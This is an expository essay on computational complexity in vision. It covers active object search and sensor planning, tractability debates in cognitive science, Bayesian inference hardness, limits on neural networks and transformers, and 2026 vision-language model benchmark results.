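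In the last column, the system gets the whole benefit of the sieve without moving. Bajcsy and colleagues describe the 1992 result as a comparison between a guided series of images and a "blind, unguided" single image. The saving in computation comes from the guidance rather than the movement. Movement is worthwhile when the first image doesn't contain the answer, as with the knife behind the bowl, because no amount of computing on that image would help.

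Views also affect how much a system has to learn. *A Computational Learning Theory of Active Object Recognition Under Uncertainty* proves that, under certain conditions, a system that chooses its views can learn to locate and recognise objects from a number of examples that grows only polynomially. Passive approaches have no such guarantee, though this doesn't prove that they must fail.

### Choosing views on a budget

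A robot with a limited battery can't look everywhere, so it has to decide which views are worth taking. Ye and Tsotsos (1999), in *Sensor Planning for 3D Object Search*, gave this problem its first formal definition. They divide a room into small cubes and give each cube c a probability p(c) that the target is centred there. An action f consists of taking a picture with a particular camera position, direction and zoom, then running a recognition program on it. The detection function b(c, f) is the probability that action f finds the target if it is in cube c. The chance that the action succeeds is therefore

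P(f) = the sum over all cubes c of p(c) × b(c, f).

Each action also takes a certain time. The sensor planning problem is to choose a set of actions that maximizes the chance of finding the target within a total time K.

A failed look in one place makes it more likely that the object is somewhere else. Suppose a ball has a 60 per cent chance of being on a table and a 40 per cent chance of being on a shelf, and that a look at the table has an 80 per cent chance of finding the ball if it is there. If the look fails, the chance that the ball is on the table falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.40), or 23 per cent, so the shelf becomes the better place to look next.

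Ye and Tsotsos proved that sensor planning is NP-hard by considering the special case in which no two actions can find the target in the same cube. The actions' probabilities of success then add up, and the problem becomes Knapsack, with actions as items, probabilities as values, times as sizes and the time limit K as the knapsack's capacity. Sarmiento, Murrieta-Cid and Hutchinson (2003), in *An Efficient Strategy for Rapidly Finding an Object in a Polygonal World*, found that searching a floor plan for an object is also NP-hard.

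Kube's objection to the theorem about Visual Match also applies to the special case. With 544 possible actions and a limit of 600 seconds, a table of the best probability for each number of seconds has only 326,944 entries. But the general problem is hard even without large numbers, because views usually overlap. If every action takes the same time and is certain to find the target in any cube it covers, the task is to pick a fixed number of views that together cover as much probability as possible. This includes the maximum coverage problem, which is strongly NP-hard. Sensor planning is therefore a better example of a hard problem in vision than Visual Match, although real rooms may not produce the patterns of overlap that make it hard.

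### Taking the best next look

In practice, robots use a greedy strategy. The program picks the action with the highest chance of success per second. If that action fails, the program updates the probabilities and picks again. Ye and Tsotsos proved that this strategy is optimal if all actions take the same time and no two cover the same cube. If views overlap but actions still take equal time, the strategy achieves at least 63 per cent of the best possible chance of success, by a general result from 1978.

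When searches take different amounts of time, the greedy choice can waste some of the time available. Suppose a robot has ten minutes to find some keys. Searching a bookcase takes six minutes and has a 35 per cent chance of success, while searching either of two desks takes five minutes and has a 25 per cent chance. The bookcase has the highest chance of success per minute, but searching it leaves too little time for a desk. Searching both desks instead would give a 50 per cent chance.

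Shubina and Tsotsos (2008), in *Visual search for an Object in a 3D Environment*, tested greedy search on a wheeled robot with a stereo camera. In their laboratory, the robot could choose from 32 positions and 17 camera directions, giving 544 possible actions and about 47 trillion ordered sequences of five different actions. They compared four rules for choosing the next action, each with and without the information that the target was on one of the tables. They ran each combination 20 times, and 91 per cent of the 160 runs succeeded. The results table gives averages for three of the rules.

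| Rule | Actions, no hint | Actions, with hint | Minutes, no hint | Minutes, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the most promising view anywhere in the room | 9.4 | 5.0 | 16.2 | 10.4 |
| Finish looking here, then go to the most promising position | 8.7 | 5.5 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| Finish looking here, then go to the position with the most promise per metre | 8.5 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

The rules needed similar numbers of views, but the first sent the robot back and forth across the room. Without the hint, the robot travelled 22 metres on average under the first rule and less than four under the third. The hint reduced the number of views by more than a third under every rule. The experiment shows that greedy search can be good enough in an ordinary room. Nobody calculated the best possible plan, so the experiment doesn't show how close greedy search comes to it.

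A wrong hint about where an object is can make a search take longer than no hint. In an earlier test by Ye and Tsotsos, a camera searched for a baseball on one of three tables. The search took one action when the program had a correct hint about the table, 8 to 10 when it went through the views in a fixed order, and 7 to 11.5 when the hint was wrong.

A robot can also generate its own hints. In *Integrating Three Mechanisms of Visual Attention for Active Visual Search* (Rasouli and Tsotsos, 2017), a robot marked distant regions that stood out or matched the target's colour, even though they were too far away for its recognition program to identify. Over 106 searches, this reduced the average number of actions from 8.3 to 6.8 and the time from 15 minutes to 11.7. However, objects that stood out sometimes led the robot away from the target.

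### More views of the blocks

Labelling a single line drawing of flat-faced solids is NP-complete. Solbach and colleagues ask whether more views would change that result, how many it would take, and how to choose the next one. They built their scene generator to help answer these questions. Users set the number of objects, the lighting and whether objects may touch or intersect, and can request a picture from any camera position.

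If the extra views come with the drawing, the problem is at least as hard as before, because each of them might be a copy of the first. A viewer who can choose the views has a much easier problem. Two views from known positions a short distance apart give the depth of any corner that appears in both, by triangulation. From the depths, the viewer can calculate whether two visible faces meet in a ridge or a valley, without searching through combinations of labels. The viewer still has to match corners between the two views, but the number of possible pairs grows only with the square of the number of corners. A third view can settle many of the ambiguous matches.

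Some of the difficulty then moves to choosing the views. Finding the fewest viewpoints that together cover every part of a floor plan is itself NP-hard. Ye and Tsotsos accept this trade-off in object search, where a well-placed camera makes the image easier to analyse but working out where to place it takes computation. The trade-off is usually worthwhile because a viewer rarely needs the fewest possible views.

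Experiments with the generator can show how much extra views help on typical scenes, but not whether the problem is NP-complete, because random scenes rarely include the hard cases.

### Robots that react without planning

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, wanted robots to do without this kind of planning. He built them from layers of simple behaviours, such as "turn away from obstacles", that connect sensors to motors with no central model of the world. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) argues that the design of computers has shaped theories of thought, and that biological intelligence is completely different.

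Tsotsos (1995), in *Behaviorist intelligence and the scaling problem*, replied that such a robot still has to search the image for a stimulus before it can react to it. Without an explicit description of the target to guide it, Tsotsos argues, the robot faces unbounded visual search, with its exponential number of subsets. The approach might therefore work for simple robots but could not scale to human abilities.

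Brooks can answer that a robot may use knowledge of its target without storing a description of it. His student Jonathan Connell built a robot that collected soda cans by following the walls of a room and examining only the area in front of it. Its search was bounded because its wiring and routines determined what to look for and where. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) makes a similar point in Brooks's favour, that a creature whose perception is tuned to the properties that matter for its tasks can cope with fairly sophisticated surroundings without concepts. Brooks can also use Kube's objection, since a robot's camera, too, records brightness as small numbers.

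Tsotsos's argument therefore works only against a robot that is not allowed to use its target in any form, and Connell's robot could use its target. Scaling is a more serious worry when the right action depends on several stimuli together. Fifty stimuli need only 50 detectors, but they can occur in more than 10¹⁵ combinations, and a designer can't wire in a separate response to each combination. Giving some behaviours priority over others partly avoids this problem, because a robot about to hit a wall can ignore everything else. Kirsh also thinks that what a creature can do without concepts is limited, but he bases this on what concepts make possible rather than on how much computation search takes.

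### Are these two objects the same?

In *The Psychophysics of Human Three-Dimensional Active Visuospatial Problem-Solving*, Solbach and Tsotsos (2023) studied how people choose views when they are free to move. Participants walked around two real objects and judged whether they were the same, while the researchers recorded their head movements and gaze.

Solbach and Tsotsos didn't train their participants, who were still right 93.8 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy didn't improve over the trials, but practice affected response times, head movements and the number of fixations (the eye's brief pauses between movements). Participants seem to have started with a method that worked and then made it more efficient. *Visual attention and its intimate links to spatial cognition* suggests which attentional abilities such a method needs. For example, someone who notices a feature on one object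 has to look for it on the other, and it helps to avoid returning to views already checked.

Solbach's dissertation, *Active Observers in a 3D World*, reports that every trial took at least six fixations and that people's effort grew roughly in proportion to the size of the object. Many methods would produce this growth, so it doesn't show which one people used. The high accuracy also doesn't show that moving made the task easier, because that would require a comparison with people who saw the same objects from a single position.

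The task has proved difficult for some AI systems. Solbach and Tsotsos (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning's Struggle with Visuospatial Reasoning*, tried to train agents on it with several forms of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Only curriculum learning, which starts with easy versions and works up, produced a usable agent. Even then, the researchers had to simplify the task until it only distantly resembled the one people had done. The agents relied on a few viewpoints and often looked at the same place repeatedly.

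Solbach and Tsotsos conclude that reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have the foundation to match people here. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because people come to their first trial with a lifetime of experience handling objects. The result is also little evidence about vision-language models, which learn from huge numbers of images before anyone gives them a task, and some of which can already crop and zoom within a fixed picture. It isn't clear evidence that the task is computationally hard, either. An agent that has to take many views before it finds out whether its answer was right gets very little information about which views were useful, so it may fail to learn a task that would take little computation to perform.

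## Must a theory of perception be computationally tractable?

When Tsotsos objected to Brooks's robots, he relied on the general rule that no creature can be doing a task that would take too much computation. Van Rooij's tractable cognition thesis applies this rule to the mind, holding that every function a mind computes is tractable. Any set of experimental results fits many functions, and a theorist can use the rule to discard some of them before running another experiment.

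### Two meanings of "tractable"

Most cognitive scientists who accept the rule take "tractable" to mean computable in polynomial time. Van Rooij thinks this is too strict. In her version, a cognitive function only has to be fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. Formally, some algorithm must compute it in at most f(k) × nᶜ steps, where n is the size of the input, k is the parameter and c is a constant. f(k) can grow arbitrarily fast, but the exponent of n cannot depend on k.

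The table compares four running times when k is 10.

| Steps | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | Time for n = 1,000 at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | a number with 302 digits | beyond any comparison |
| nᵏ | 10²⁰ | 10³⁰ | 32 trillion years |
| n³ | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 1 second |
| 2ᵏ × n | 102,400 | 1,024,000 | 0.001 seconds |

An algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps doesn't run in polynomial time, because k can vary, but here it is almost a thousand times faster than one that takes n³. If k rose to 40, the first algorithm would need about 13 days. An algorithm that takes nᵏ steps is polynomial for any fixed k, but van Rooij's standard excludes it because it can take far too long, as the table shows.

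A theory can fail the polynomial standard without requiring more computation than a brain can do. For example, an algorithm that takes 2 to the power √n steps isn't polynomial, but it needs only 1,024 steps when n is 100. Van Rooij's standard can be too easy to meet, because every computable problem is fixed-parameter tractable if the parameter k is the size of the whole input. A theorist who uses it therefore has to name a parameter and show independently that it is small in the situations people face. The brightness range of a pixel meets this requirement in Visual Match.

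Some evidence from outside vision favours the looser standard. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews work on categorization, language and social reasoning, and describes several cases in which the polynomial version fails but the fixed-parameter version holds. In one case of social reasoning, however, the tasks people seem to find harder are not the computationally harder ones.

### Short cuts, typical cases and small inputs

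Many psychologists reply that people use heuristics, quick methods that usually give a good answer, instead of solving intractable problems exactly. Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2010), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, reject this as an explanation of how people compute an intractable function, because a heuristic that sometimes gives a different answer computes a different function.

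Suppose a theorist holds that people see the consistent interpretation of a line drawing, and that they find it by giving each junction its most likely reading. For a drawing with an unusual corner, these claims predict different percepts, so evidence for one is evidence against the other. If P differs from NP, the claims must disagree on infinitely many drawings, because finding a consistent interpretation is NP-hard. If this fast heuristic failed on only finitely many drawings, adding a stored list of the right answers for those would produce a fast exact method, which can't exist for an NP-hard problem under that assumption.

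This is a good argument about what people compute, but the intractable function can still be useful as a standard. Greedy camera placement, for instance, is guaranteed to achieve at least 63 per cent of the best possible result, even though finding the best plan is NP-hard.

Others object that the worst case may almost never happen. Van Rooij answers that if certain inputs don't occur, the theorist should exclude them and analyse the worst case among the rest. Describing the remaining inputs is difficult. Kirousis's count of unsettled Y junctions does it for line drawings, but *Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* concedes that the manageable part of vision as a whole is not easy to characterize. Until someone characterizes it, good average performance on realistic images is a reason to keep a theory, even if nobody can yet explain why it performs well.

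Van Rooij agrees with the objection that intractability doesn't matter when inputs are small. A display of 12 items, for example, has only 4,096 subsets. But about a million fibres carry the image from the eye. The objection therefore applies to perception only after an earlier stage has grouped the image into a few items, and that stage needs its own explanation.

### Behaving "as if"

Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford, two psychologists who explain behaviour as a good solution to the problems people face, don't think their theories need to be tractable. They argue that people can behave as if they had worked out the best response without actually working it out, just as birds fly without calculating the aerodynamics of their wings.

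Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider five things that "as if" might mean here. Two of them are that people use heuristics or approximations. The other three are:

- A physical process produces the answer without computing it. Some researchers have claimed, for example, that soap bubbles solve the Steiner tree problem of finding the shortest network between points. Such claims have not held up.
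- The computation is unconscious, or happens in a neural network. NP-hardness applies to every algorithm, so this makes no difference.
- Evolution or learning did the work in advance. They could have produced the method people use, but they can't have stored an answer for every image a person might see.

Chater and Oaksford accept part of the last point and give an example from perception. They note that in leading theories of how people organize what they see, the brain searches on the spot for the simplest or most likely interpretation, and that this calculation is intractable.

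Van Rooij and colleagues do accept one meaning of "as if". People may compute a restricted function that agrees with the theorist's function on normal inputs, just as a bird can fly in ordinary winds but not in every storm. This version is testable, because people's answers should differ from the theory's predictions when the inputs are abnormal enough.

A more radical objection is that cognition isn't computation. Van Rooij replies that many people who say this are only rejecting the idea that cognition manipulates symbols, whereas complexity theory applies equally to neural networks and to most dynamical systems. She accepts that complexity theory doesn't apply to a system that cycles through states forever and never produces an output. Perception may be partly like that, but a person who presses a key to report a target has produced an output, and one can ask how much work it took. She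 suggests that testing for tractability is useful even to someone who rejects computation altogether, because if every computational theory of some ability turned out to be intractable, that would give reason to doubt that the ability is computational.

### Finding the most probable scene

Bayesian theories of perception are an important case for the test. On these theories, the visual system combines knowledge of how common different scenes are with knowledge of how likely each scene is to produce the image on the retina. From these it works out how probable each scene is, given the image.

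Theorists often represent such knowledge as a Bayesian network. Each variable, such as whether a surface is in shadow, has a table of its probabilities given the few variables that directly influence it. Listing every combination of 100 yes-or-no variables would take 2¹⁰⁰ rows, but the network needs only 100 small tables.

Storing the knowledge compactly doesn't make it easy to use. Suppose a scene has 20 hidden features, each present or absent with equal probability, and a set of rules that each involve three features. A detector always responds when the features satisfy every rule, and otherwise misfires once in a trillion times. When the detector responds, the system must judge whether it misfired. If exactly one of the 1,048,576 combinations of features satisfies every rule, the probability of a misfire is about one in a million. If none does, a misfire is certain. The system therefore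 has to determine whether any combination satisfies every rule, which is Cook's satisfiability problem. It could check every combination of 20 features, but with several hundred features and a correspondingly rarer misfire, no known method is reliably fast.

### Why a rough answer can be just as hard

In the example, an estimate off by as much as 40 percentage points would still distinguish a probability of one in a million from certainty. So a fast method whose estimates were always within that margin would also solve the satisfiability problem.

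Sampling doesn't avoid this problem. A simple sampling program would generate scenes at random, keep those in which the detector responds, and count the misfires among them. With one valid combination, it would generate about a million scenes for every one it kept, and each extra feature would double that number. It would do even worse with real images, because a random scene would almost never produce exactly the image on the retina. Better sampling methods concentrate on promising scenes, but none can be both fast and accurate for every network unless a widely held assumption about randomized algorithms is wrong.

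Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij make the same point in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* about the most probable explanation, the single combination of hypotheses that is likeliest given the evidence. It is NP-hard to find this combination, one that is nearly as probable, or one whose probability is above a chosen threshold, however low.

"Approximate" can also mean different things. Kwisthout (2015) notes that computer scientists usually mean an answer whose value is within some bound of the best value. For perception, one might instead want an answer that resembles the best one, or one that is usually identical to it. A see-through drawing of a cube, for example, has two readings that are about equally probable, but corners that are near in one are far away in the other. Each reading is therefore close to the other in probability but a poor approximation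 of its structure. Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian models of cognition show that we are epistemically rational*, rejects the idea that the mind approximates Bayesian rationality at all, given a reasonable understanding of the word.

Programs that approximate Bayesian inference often run fast and perform well. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that they succeed because their inputs belong to a class of problems for which the computation is tractable. To base a theory of the mind on this success, a researcher has to identify that class and show that the problems people face belong to it.

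### Restrictions that make inference easy

The best-known restriction is on a network's treewidth, which measures how far its connections are from forming a simple branching tree. A chain of variables has a treewidth of 1, however long it is. When the treewidth is small, a program can work through the network piece by piece, tracking only a few variables at a time. If n variables have c possible values each and the treewidth is t, exact inference takes roughly cᵗ × n steps. Kwisthout writes in *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2016) that researchers know less about which restrictions make approximate inference tractable.

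Small treewidth is a hard condition for a theory of vision to meet. If a model gives each pixel a label and lets neighbouring labels influence one another, its network is a grid, and the treewidth of a square grid equals its width. With two possible labels per pixel, a 10 × 10 image takes about 100,000 steps. A 32 × 32 image takes 4.4 trillion, which is more than an hour at a billion steps a second, and a 100 × 100 image is infeasible.

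Other restrictions can help where treewidth doesn't. D. M. Greig and colleagues showed in 1989 that a fast exact method finds the most probable division of an image into object and background, provided that the model's links between neighbouring pixels only make matching labels more probable. The method works on grids of any width.

A highly probable interpretation is also easier to find, at least when the treewidth is already small. If the most probable interpretation has probability p, searching for it multiplies the work by c to the power log p / log(1 − p). With yes-or-no variables (c = 2), that is a factor of 2 when p is 0.5, but about 3.8 million when p is 0.1. So perception could be fast if most images have one interpretation that is much more probable than the rest. Whether they do depends on how finely the theorist divides up interpretations. For example, a photograph may almost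 certainly show a cat even though every exact arrangement of the cat's fur is improbable.

### Predicting the image

Predictive processing is an influential proposal for how a brain could carry out Bayesian inference. On this account, higher levels of the brain predict the activity of lower levels, and the brain uses its prediction errors to correct its hypotheses. Supporters use it to explain binocular rivalry, in which one eye is shown a house and the other a face, and the person sees the two alternately. They argue that a blend of house and face is improbable in advance, so the brain settles on a face, but half of the input contradicts this, and the error pushes the brain towards the house.

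The philosopher Andy Clark wrote in 2013 that a major virtue of this account was that it made Bayesian inference tractable. The idea is attractive, since a brain that only has to deal with errors should have little to do when its predictions are good. But most of the steps turn out to be NP-hard when the network is unrestricted:

| Step | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Work out what the current hypothesis predicts | NP-hard |
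| Compare the prediction with the input | polynomial time |
| Find a hypothesis that fits the input better | NP-hard |
| Choose how to change the model, what else to observe, or how to act, so as to reduce the error | NP-hard |

These steps remain hard even if a level of the brain has a single yes-or-no hypothesis and makes a single yes-or-no prediction. In the detector example, the hypothesis is that the detector has misfired, the prediction is that it will respond, and all the difficulty comes from the hidden features between them. One version of the third step, in which the brain looks for the hypothesis that leaves the least error, is also NP-hard however small the error already is.

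As in other Bayesian theories, restrictions can make these steps tractable. Predicting and updating hypotheses are tractable if the treewidth, the number of values per variable, and the numbers of hypotheses and predictions are all small. The choices in the last row of the table need a further restriction: the brain must also have few parameters to change, few extra things to observe or few ways to act. Many working models run fast because they assume probabilities follow bell curves or variables are independent. Critics say such assumptions are too simple for reasoning about causes and intentions. They may be less of a problem in a theory of early vision, where the variables are things like brightness and depth, though even there they fit sharp object boundaries badly. Nobody can yet check whether the brain meets the restrictions, because researchers don't know how quantities like treewidth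 correspond to anything measurable in neurons.

### Is it futile to pursue a single criterion?

Karl Friston's free-energy principle, which is closely related to predictive processing, holds that perception, learning and action all reduce one quantity, called free energy. Free energy is never lower than the "surprise" of the sensory input, a measure of how improbable that input is under the brain's model of the world. Calculating surprise directly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible causes. Free energy is easier to work with because the brain can start with a simple guess about the causes and adjust it.

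*Complexity Level Analysis Revisited* concludes that intractability results show "the futility of pursuing single criterion algorithms of any kind", and gives Friston's principle as the example. This doesn't follow, because a problem with one criterion can be easy. Finding the brightest pixel in an image, for example, takes one pass. Visual Match is hard because it has two criteria, a limit on difference and a goal for correlation, and it becomes trivial if either is dropped. A brain could also use different algorithms in different situations to reduce the same quantity, so a single criterion doesn't require a single algorithm.

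Tsotsos's alternative is an executive controller that picks a suitable method for each problem. But a fast controller with a fixed set of fast methods is one fast algorithm, so if P differs from NP, it can't solve every instance of an NP-hard problem. It has to leave some instances unsolved or accept some wrong answers, and a system with one criterion can do the same. Tsotsos may still be right that brains use many methods, but the variety of the tasks is a better reason to think so.

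A narrower criticism of Friston does follow, because the tractability of his theory depends on which models and guesses the brain uses. If the brain may make any guess about the causes, the guess with the lowest free energy is the exact Bayesian answer, so finding it is intractable in general. If the brain considers only simple guesses, each adjustment can take little computation, but the final guess may be far from the Bayesian answer. Friston's principle therefore needs an account of the brain's models and guesses.

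### Rejecting a theory or revising it

A hardness result could be a reason to reject a theory, or a reason to change the function that people supposedly compute. Rejection is rarely justified by hardness alone, because a restricted version of the theory may be tractable and correct. Van Rooij and colleagues recommend revising the theory in four steps:

1. Check whether the function is intractable.
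2. If it is, restrict the inputs to a plausible normal range.
3. Check whether the restricted function is tractable.
4. If no plausible restriction works, go back and reconsider the goals and the environment that the theory assumes.

A theorist can also keep the same inputs but require less of the output. Rensink (1992) did this in *The Rapid Recovery of three-Dimensional Orientation from Line Drawings* by dropping the few constraints that make line drawings hard to interpret.

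Such a revision can lead to a testable claim, as with Enns and Rensink's earlier model, which gives each junction its most likely interpretation and then compares neighbouring junctions. Rensink and Provan point out that if early vision works this way, some drawings should stand out in a search display because of the three-dimensional orientation they suggest.

In one experiment, Enns and Rensink had ten people search for a drawing among up to 11 others. When the drawings looked like rectangular blocks, each extra item added only 7 milliseconds to the time needed to find a target. A second set of drawings had lines connected in the same pattern, but the lines had different lengths and angles, and the drawings were hard to read as solid objects. With this set, each extra item added 51 milliseconds. When there was no target, each extra item added 12 milliseconds for the blocks and 96 for the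 second set.

The model implies this, but Enns and Rensink presented it after the experiments, in the same paper, so the agreement isn't a successful prediction. A stronger test would use the step that compares neighbouring junctions. Enns and Rensink estimated that information crosses a drawing at 20 to 30 milliseconds per degree of visual angle, and their drawings were less than 1.5 degrees across. Enlarging the drawings to 6 degrees should add roughly 100 milliseconds to each search, regardless of the number of items, if the larger drawings are otherwise just as easy to see.

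## What do complexity results imply about what neural networks can see?

Claims about what neural networks can't see are based on three kinds of limit: how hard it is to train a network, what a network can compute in one feedforward pass, and how existing systems perform on tests.

### Training a network with three units

In the simplest neural networks, each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results, and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold. Training is the search for weights and thresholds that give the right answers on a set of examples. In the late 1980s J. Stephen Judd defined an exact version called the loading problem, the problem of deciding whether a network with given wiring has any weights and thresholds that get every example right. He proved that this is NP-complete even for shallow networks. This is the result about training that *Complexity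 Level Analysis Revisited* lists.

Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training is already NP-complete for a network of three units. Two hidden units read the image, and an output unit answers "yes" only if both of them are on. Their proof starts from a problem that amounts to seating n guests at two tables so that no committee sits entirely at one table. Deciding whether this is possible is NP-complete. To turn it into a training problem, take images with one pixel per guest, each pixel either on or off, and ask for these answers:

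- "yes" for the blank image
- "no" for every image with exactly one pixel on
- "yes" for each image that shows the members of one committee

If some weights classify all these images correctly, they also give a valid seating. Each guest's own image must turn off at least one hidden unit, so we seat the guest at table 1 if that image turns off the first unit and at table 2 otherwise. No whole committee can end up at table 1. The blank image has a total of zero and leaves the first unit on, so that unit's threshold must be below zero. If every committee member were at table 1, each member's weight would be no higher than the threshold, and the sum of several such weights would be lower still. The committee's image would then turn off the first unit, and the network would wrongly answer "no". The same argument works for table 2. Conversely, a valid seating gives suitable weights. The first unit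 can use a weight of −1 for guests at table 1, n for everyone else, and a threshold of −½, and the second unit can use the same values with the tables swapped.

Kube's objection to Visual Match doesn't apply here, because the pixels are only ever 0 or 1. But the proof does depend on the network having only two hidden units. With n hidden units, one for each guest, and an output unit that requires all of them to be on, we can write down the weights without any search. Unit i gets a weight of −1 for guest i and 1 for every other guest, with a threshold of −½. Only guest i's image turns it off, as long as every committee has at least two members. The network then gets every example right, but this doesn't help us solve the seating problem.

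Modern networks have millions or billions of weights, so they are much more like this second network. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on 50,000 small photographs with randomly assigned labels, and the networks still fitted the labels perfectly. Practical training can also stop when the error is small, whereas the loading problem requires no errors.

Memorizing random labels doesn't help a network label new photographs. Learning a rule that carries over to new examples can be hard for other reasons. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant showed in 1989 that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some rules that are easy to compute are hard to learn from examples with any method, and making the network larger doesn't help. But their rules come from codes designed to hide patterns, and there is no obvious reason why the appearance of cats or cups should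 be hard to learn in the same way.

### Following a line in one pass

A network can't compute something its wiring doesn't allow, even with perfect training. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave the classic example in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They studied networks in which many detectors each look at a small area of the image, and a single output unit adds up their weighted responses. They proved that no such network can tell whether a figure is in one piece.

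A figure made of three long parallel lines shows why. At the left end, a short stroke joins the middle line to either the top or the bottom line, and a second stroke does the same at the right end. The figure is in one piece only if one stroke goes up and the other goes down. If the lines are long enough, no detector covers both ends, so each end adds to the total independently of the other. The left end adds a if its stroke goes up and b if it goes down, and the right end likewise adds c or d. The detectors in between add the same amount whichever way the strokes go.

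| Left stroke | Right stroke | In one piece? | Total from the two ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | up | no | a + c |
| up | down | yes | a + d |
| down | up | yes | b + c |
| down | down | no | b + d |

The two "yes" totals must be above the threshold and the two "no" totals must not be. But both pairs add up to a + b + c + d, so this is impossible.

A network with more layers can overcome this obstacle by comparing the two ends. A related limit applies to transformers, the kind of network behind most vision-language models (AI models that take in images and text and answer in text). A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in each one an operation called self-attention lets every part of the input draw on every other part. Self-attention mixes information and, unlike attention in Tsotsos's sense, need not select or suppress anything. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023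 that every problem a transformer can solve in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, provided that its internal numbers have modest precision. TC⁰ consists of the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with polynomially many gates, including gates that take a majority vote.

One task this could rule out is tracing a long curve. Suppose five ropes run across a picture from left to right and keep crossing. If the picture is cut into n vertical strips, the ropes are shuffled into a new order in each strip, and finding where the top rope ends up requires combining the n shuffles in order. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that combining shuffles of five things is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input size. Few complexity theorists believe that TC⁰ and NC¹ are the same. If they differ, no transformer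 can follow the rope in one pass for pictures of every length. A transformer could do this with four ropes, because shuffles of four things have a simpler structure.

This limit applies to arbitrarily long pictures, and it may never matter for a photograph. A network can work out how each pair of neighbouring strips shuffles the ropes, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on, so a thousand strips take ten rounds. Qwen3.8-27B, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 layers according to Qwen, or about six for each round.

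Recurrence removes the limit on length. A network that feeds its output back into itself can track one position on the rope and move along strip by strip, so a longer picture only takes more time. People seem to do something similar. Pierre Jolicoeur, Shimon Ullman and Marilynne Mackay found in 1986 that people take longer to say whether two marks lie on the same curve when the marks are further apart along it.

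Step-by-step reasoning gives a transformer a kind of recurrence, because the model writes down intermediate results and reads them back. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2024 that transformers that can write down polynomially many steps can solve exactly the problems in P. So for any tractable visual problem, some setting of the weights would solve it, although training may not find those weights.

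### Tests that networks used to fail

Drew Linsley and colleagues turned curve tracing into a test called Pathfinder in 2018. Each image contains several dashed curves and two dots, and the network has to decide whether the dots lie on the same curve. A single recurrent layer matched or beat every feedforward network they tried, including some with orders of magnitude more weights. In 2020, Yi Tay and colleagues made the task harder by presenting each image as a sequence of 16,384 pixels, and every model they tested did no better than guessing. A year later, Albert Gu and colleagues reached 88 per cent accuracy with a model that carries a running summary along the sequence. In 2023, Ido Amos and colleagues found that ordinary transformers could do about as well if they first learned to fill in missing pixels in the same images.

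Junkyung Kim, Matthew Ricci and Thomas Serre reported in 2018 that feedforward networks also struggled to judge whether two shapes were the same, although they easily learned how shapes were arranged. In 2021, Christina Funke and colleagues took a standard feedforward network that had already learned to classify photographs and trained it on such problems. It got more than 90 per cent right, so the earlier failure had not revealed a limit on feedforward networks. Recurrence helped with Pathfinder, but better training was enough for both tasks.

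Researchers then gave similar tasks to vision-language models. In BlindTest, from 2024, a model has to count the points where two lines cross, name a circled letter, or follow a coloured path on a subway-style map, according to *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026). *BabyVision* (2026) collected 388 questions that need little or no language. The best model in January 2026 got 49.7 per cent right, compared with 94.1 per cent for adults. Google's Gemini got 83.3 per cent on a task that required tracing lines through intersections, while most other models scored zero, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*.

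These scores rose quickly. By August, Qwen reported 65.7 per cent on BabyVision for Qwen3.8-27B, compared with 28.9 per cent for an earlier model of the same size. The new model keeps the basic architecture of the Qwen3.5 series, so most of the gain probably came from training.

### Counting, tracing and spatial relations in late 2026

Two studies from autumn 2026 tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was the strongest model overall in both. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) combined 55 existing benchmarks and compared the results with published human scores where these existed. For *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,876 new questions and kept only those that three people had all answered correctly and that models had not already mastered. Each model had three tries at a question, which counted as solved if any answer was right.

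| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations in flat images | 96.0% | 95.8% | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Spatial relations in depth or across several views | 89.6% | 94.1% | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Telling fine details apart | 86.1% | 96.5% | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Counting | 82.7% | 94.0% | Rasheed and colleagues |
| Counting, hard questions | 27.5% | all three right | Su and colleagues |
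| Tracing lines, hard questions | 84.0% | all three right | Su and colleagues |
| Direction from another point of view, hard questions | 56.5% | all three right | Su and colleagues |

The two counting figures differ so much mainly because of how the researchers chose the questions. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 10.7 per cent on the hard counting questions but 62.4 per cent on those in another benchmark, PerceptionBench. So the 27.5 per cent figure doesn't estimate how often GPT-6 Astra miscounts in everyday use. But its errors can be large. One image contains 106 rings of exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and in three tries GPT-6 Astra answered 56, 78 and 121.

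The binding of features to objects is harder to assess. Declan Campbell and colleagues found in 2024 that vision-language models got worse at finding an object defined by both colour and shape as the number of objects grew, much as Treisman's theory predicts for people who can't use attention. Neither of the two autumn studies has a separate score for binding, so they don't show how far newer models have overcome this weakness.

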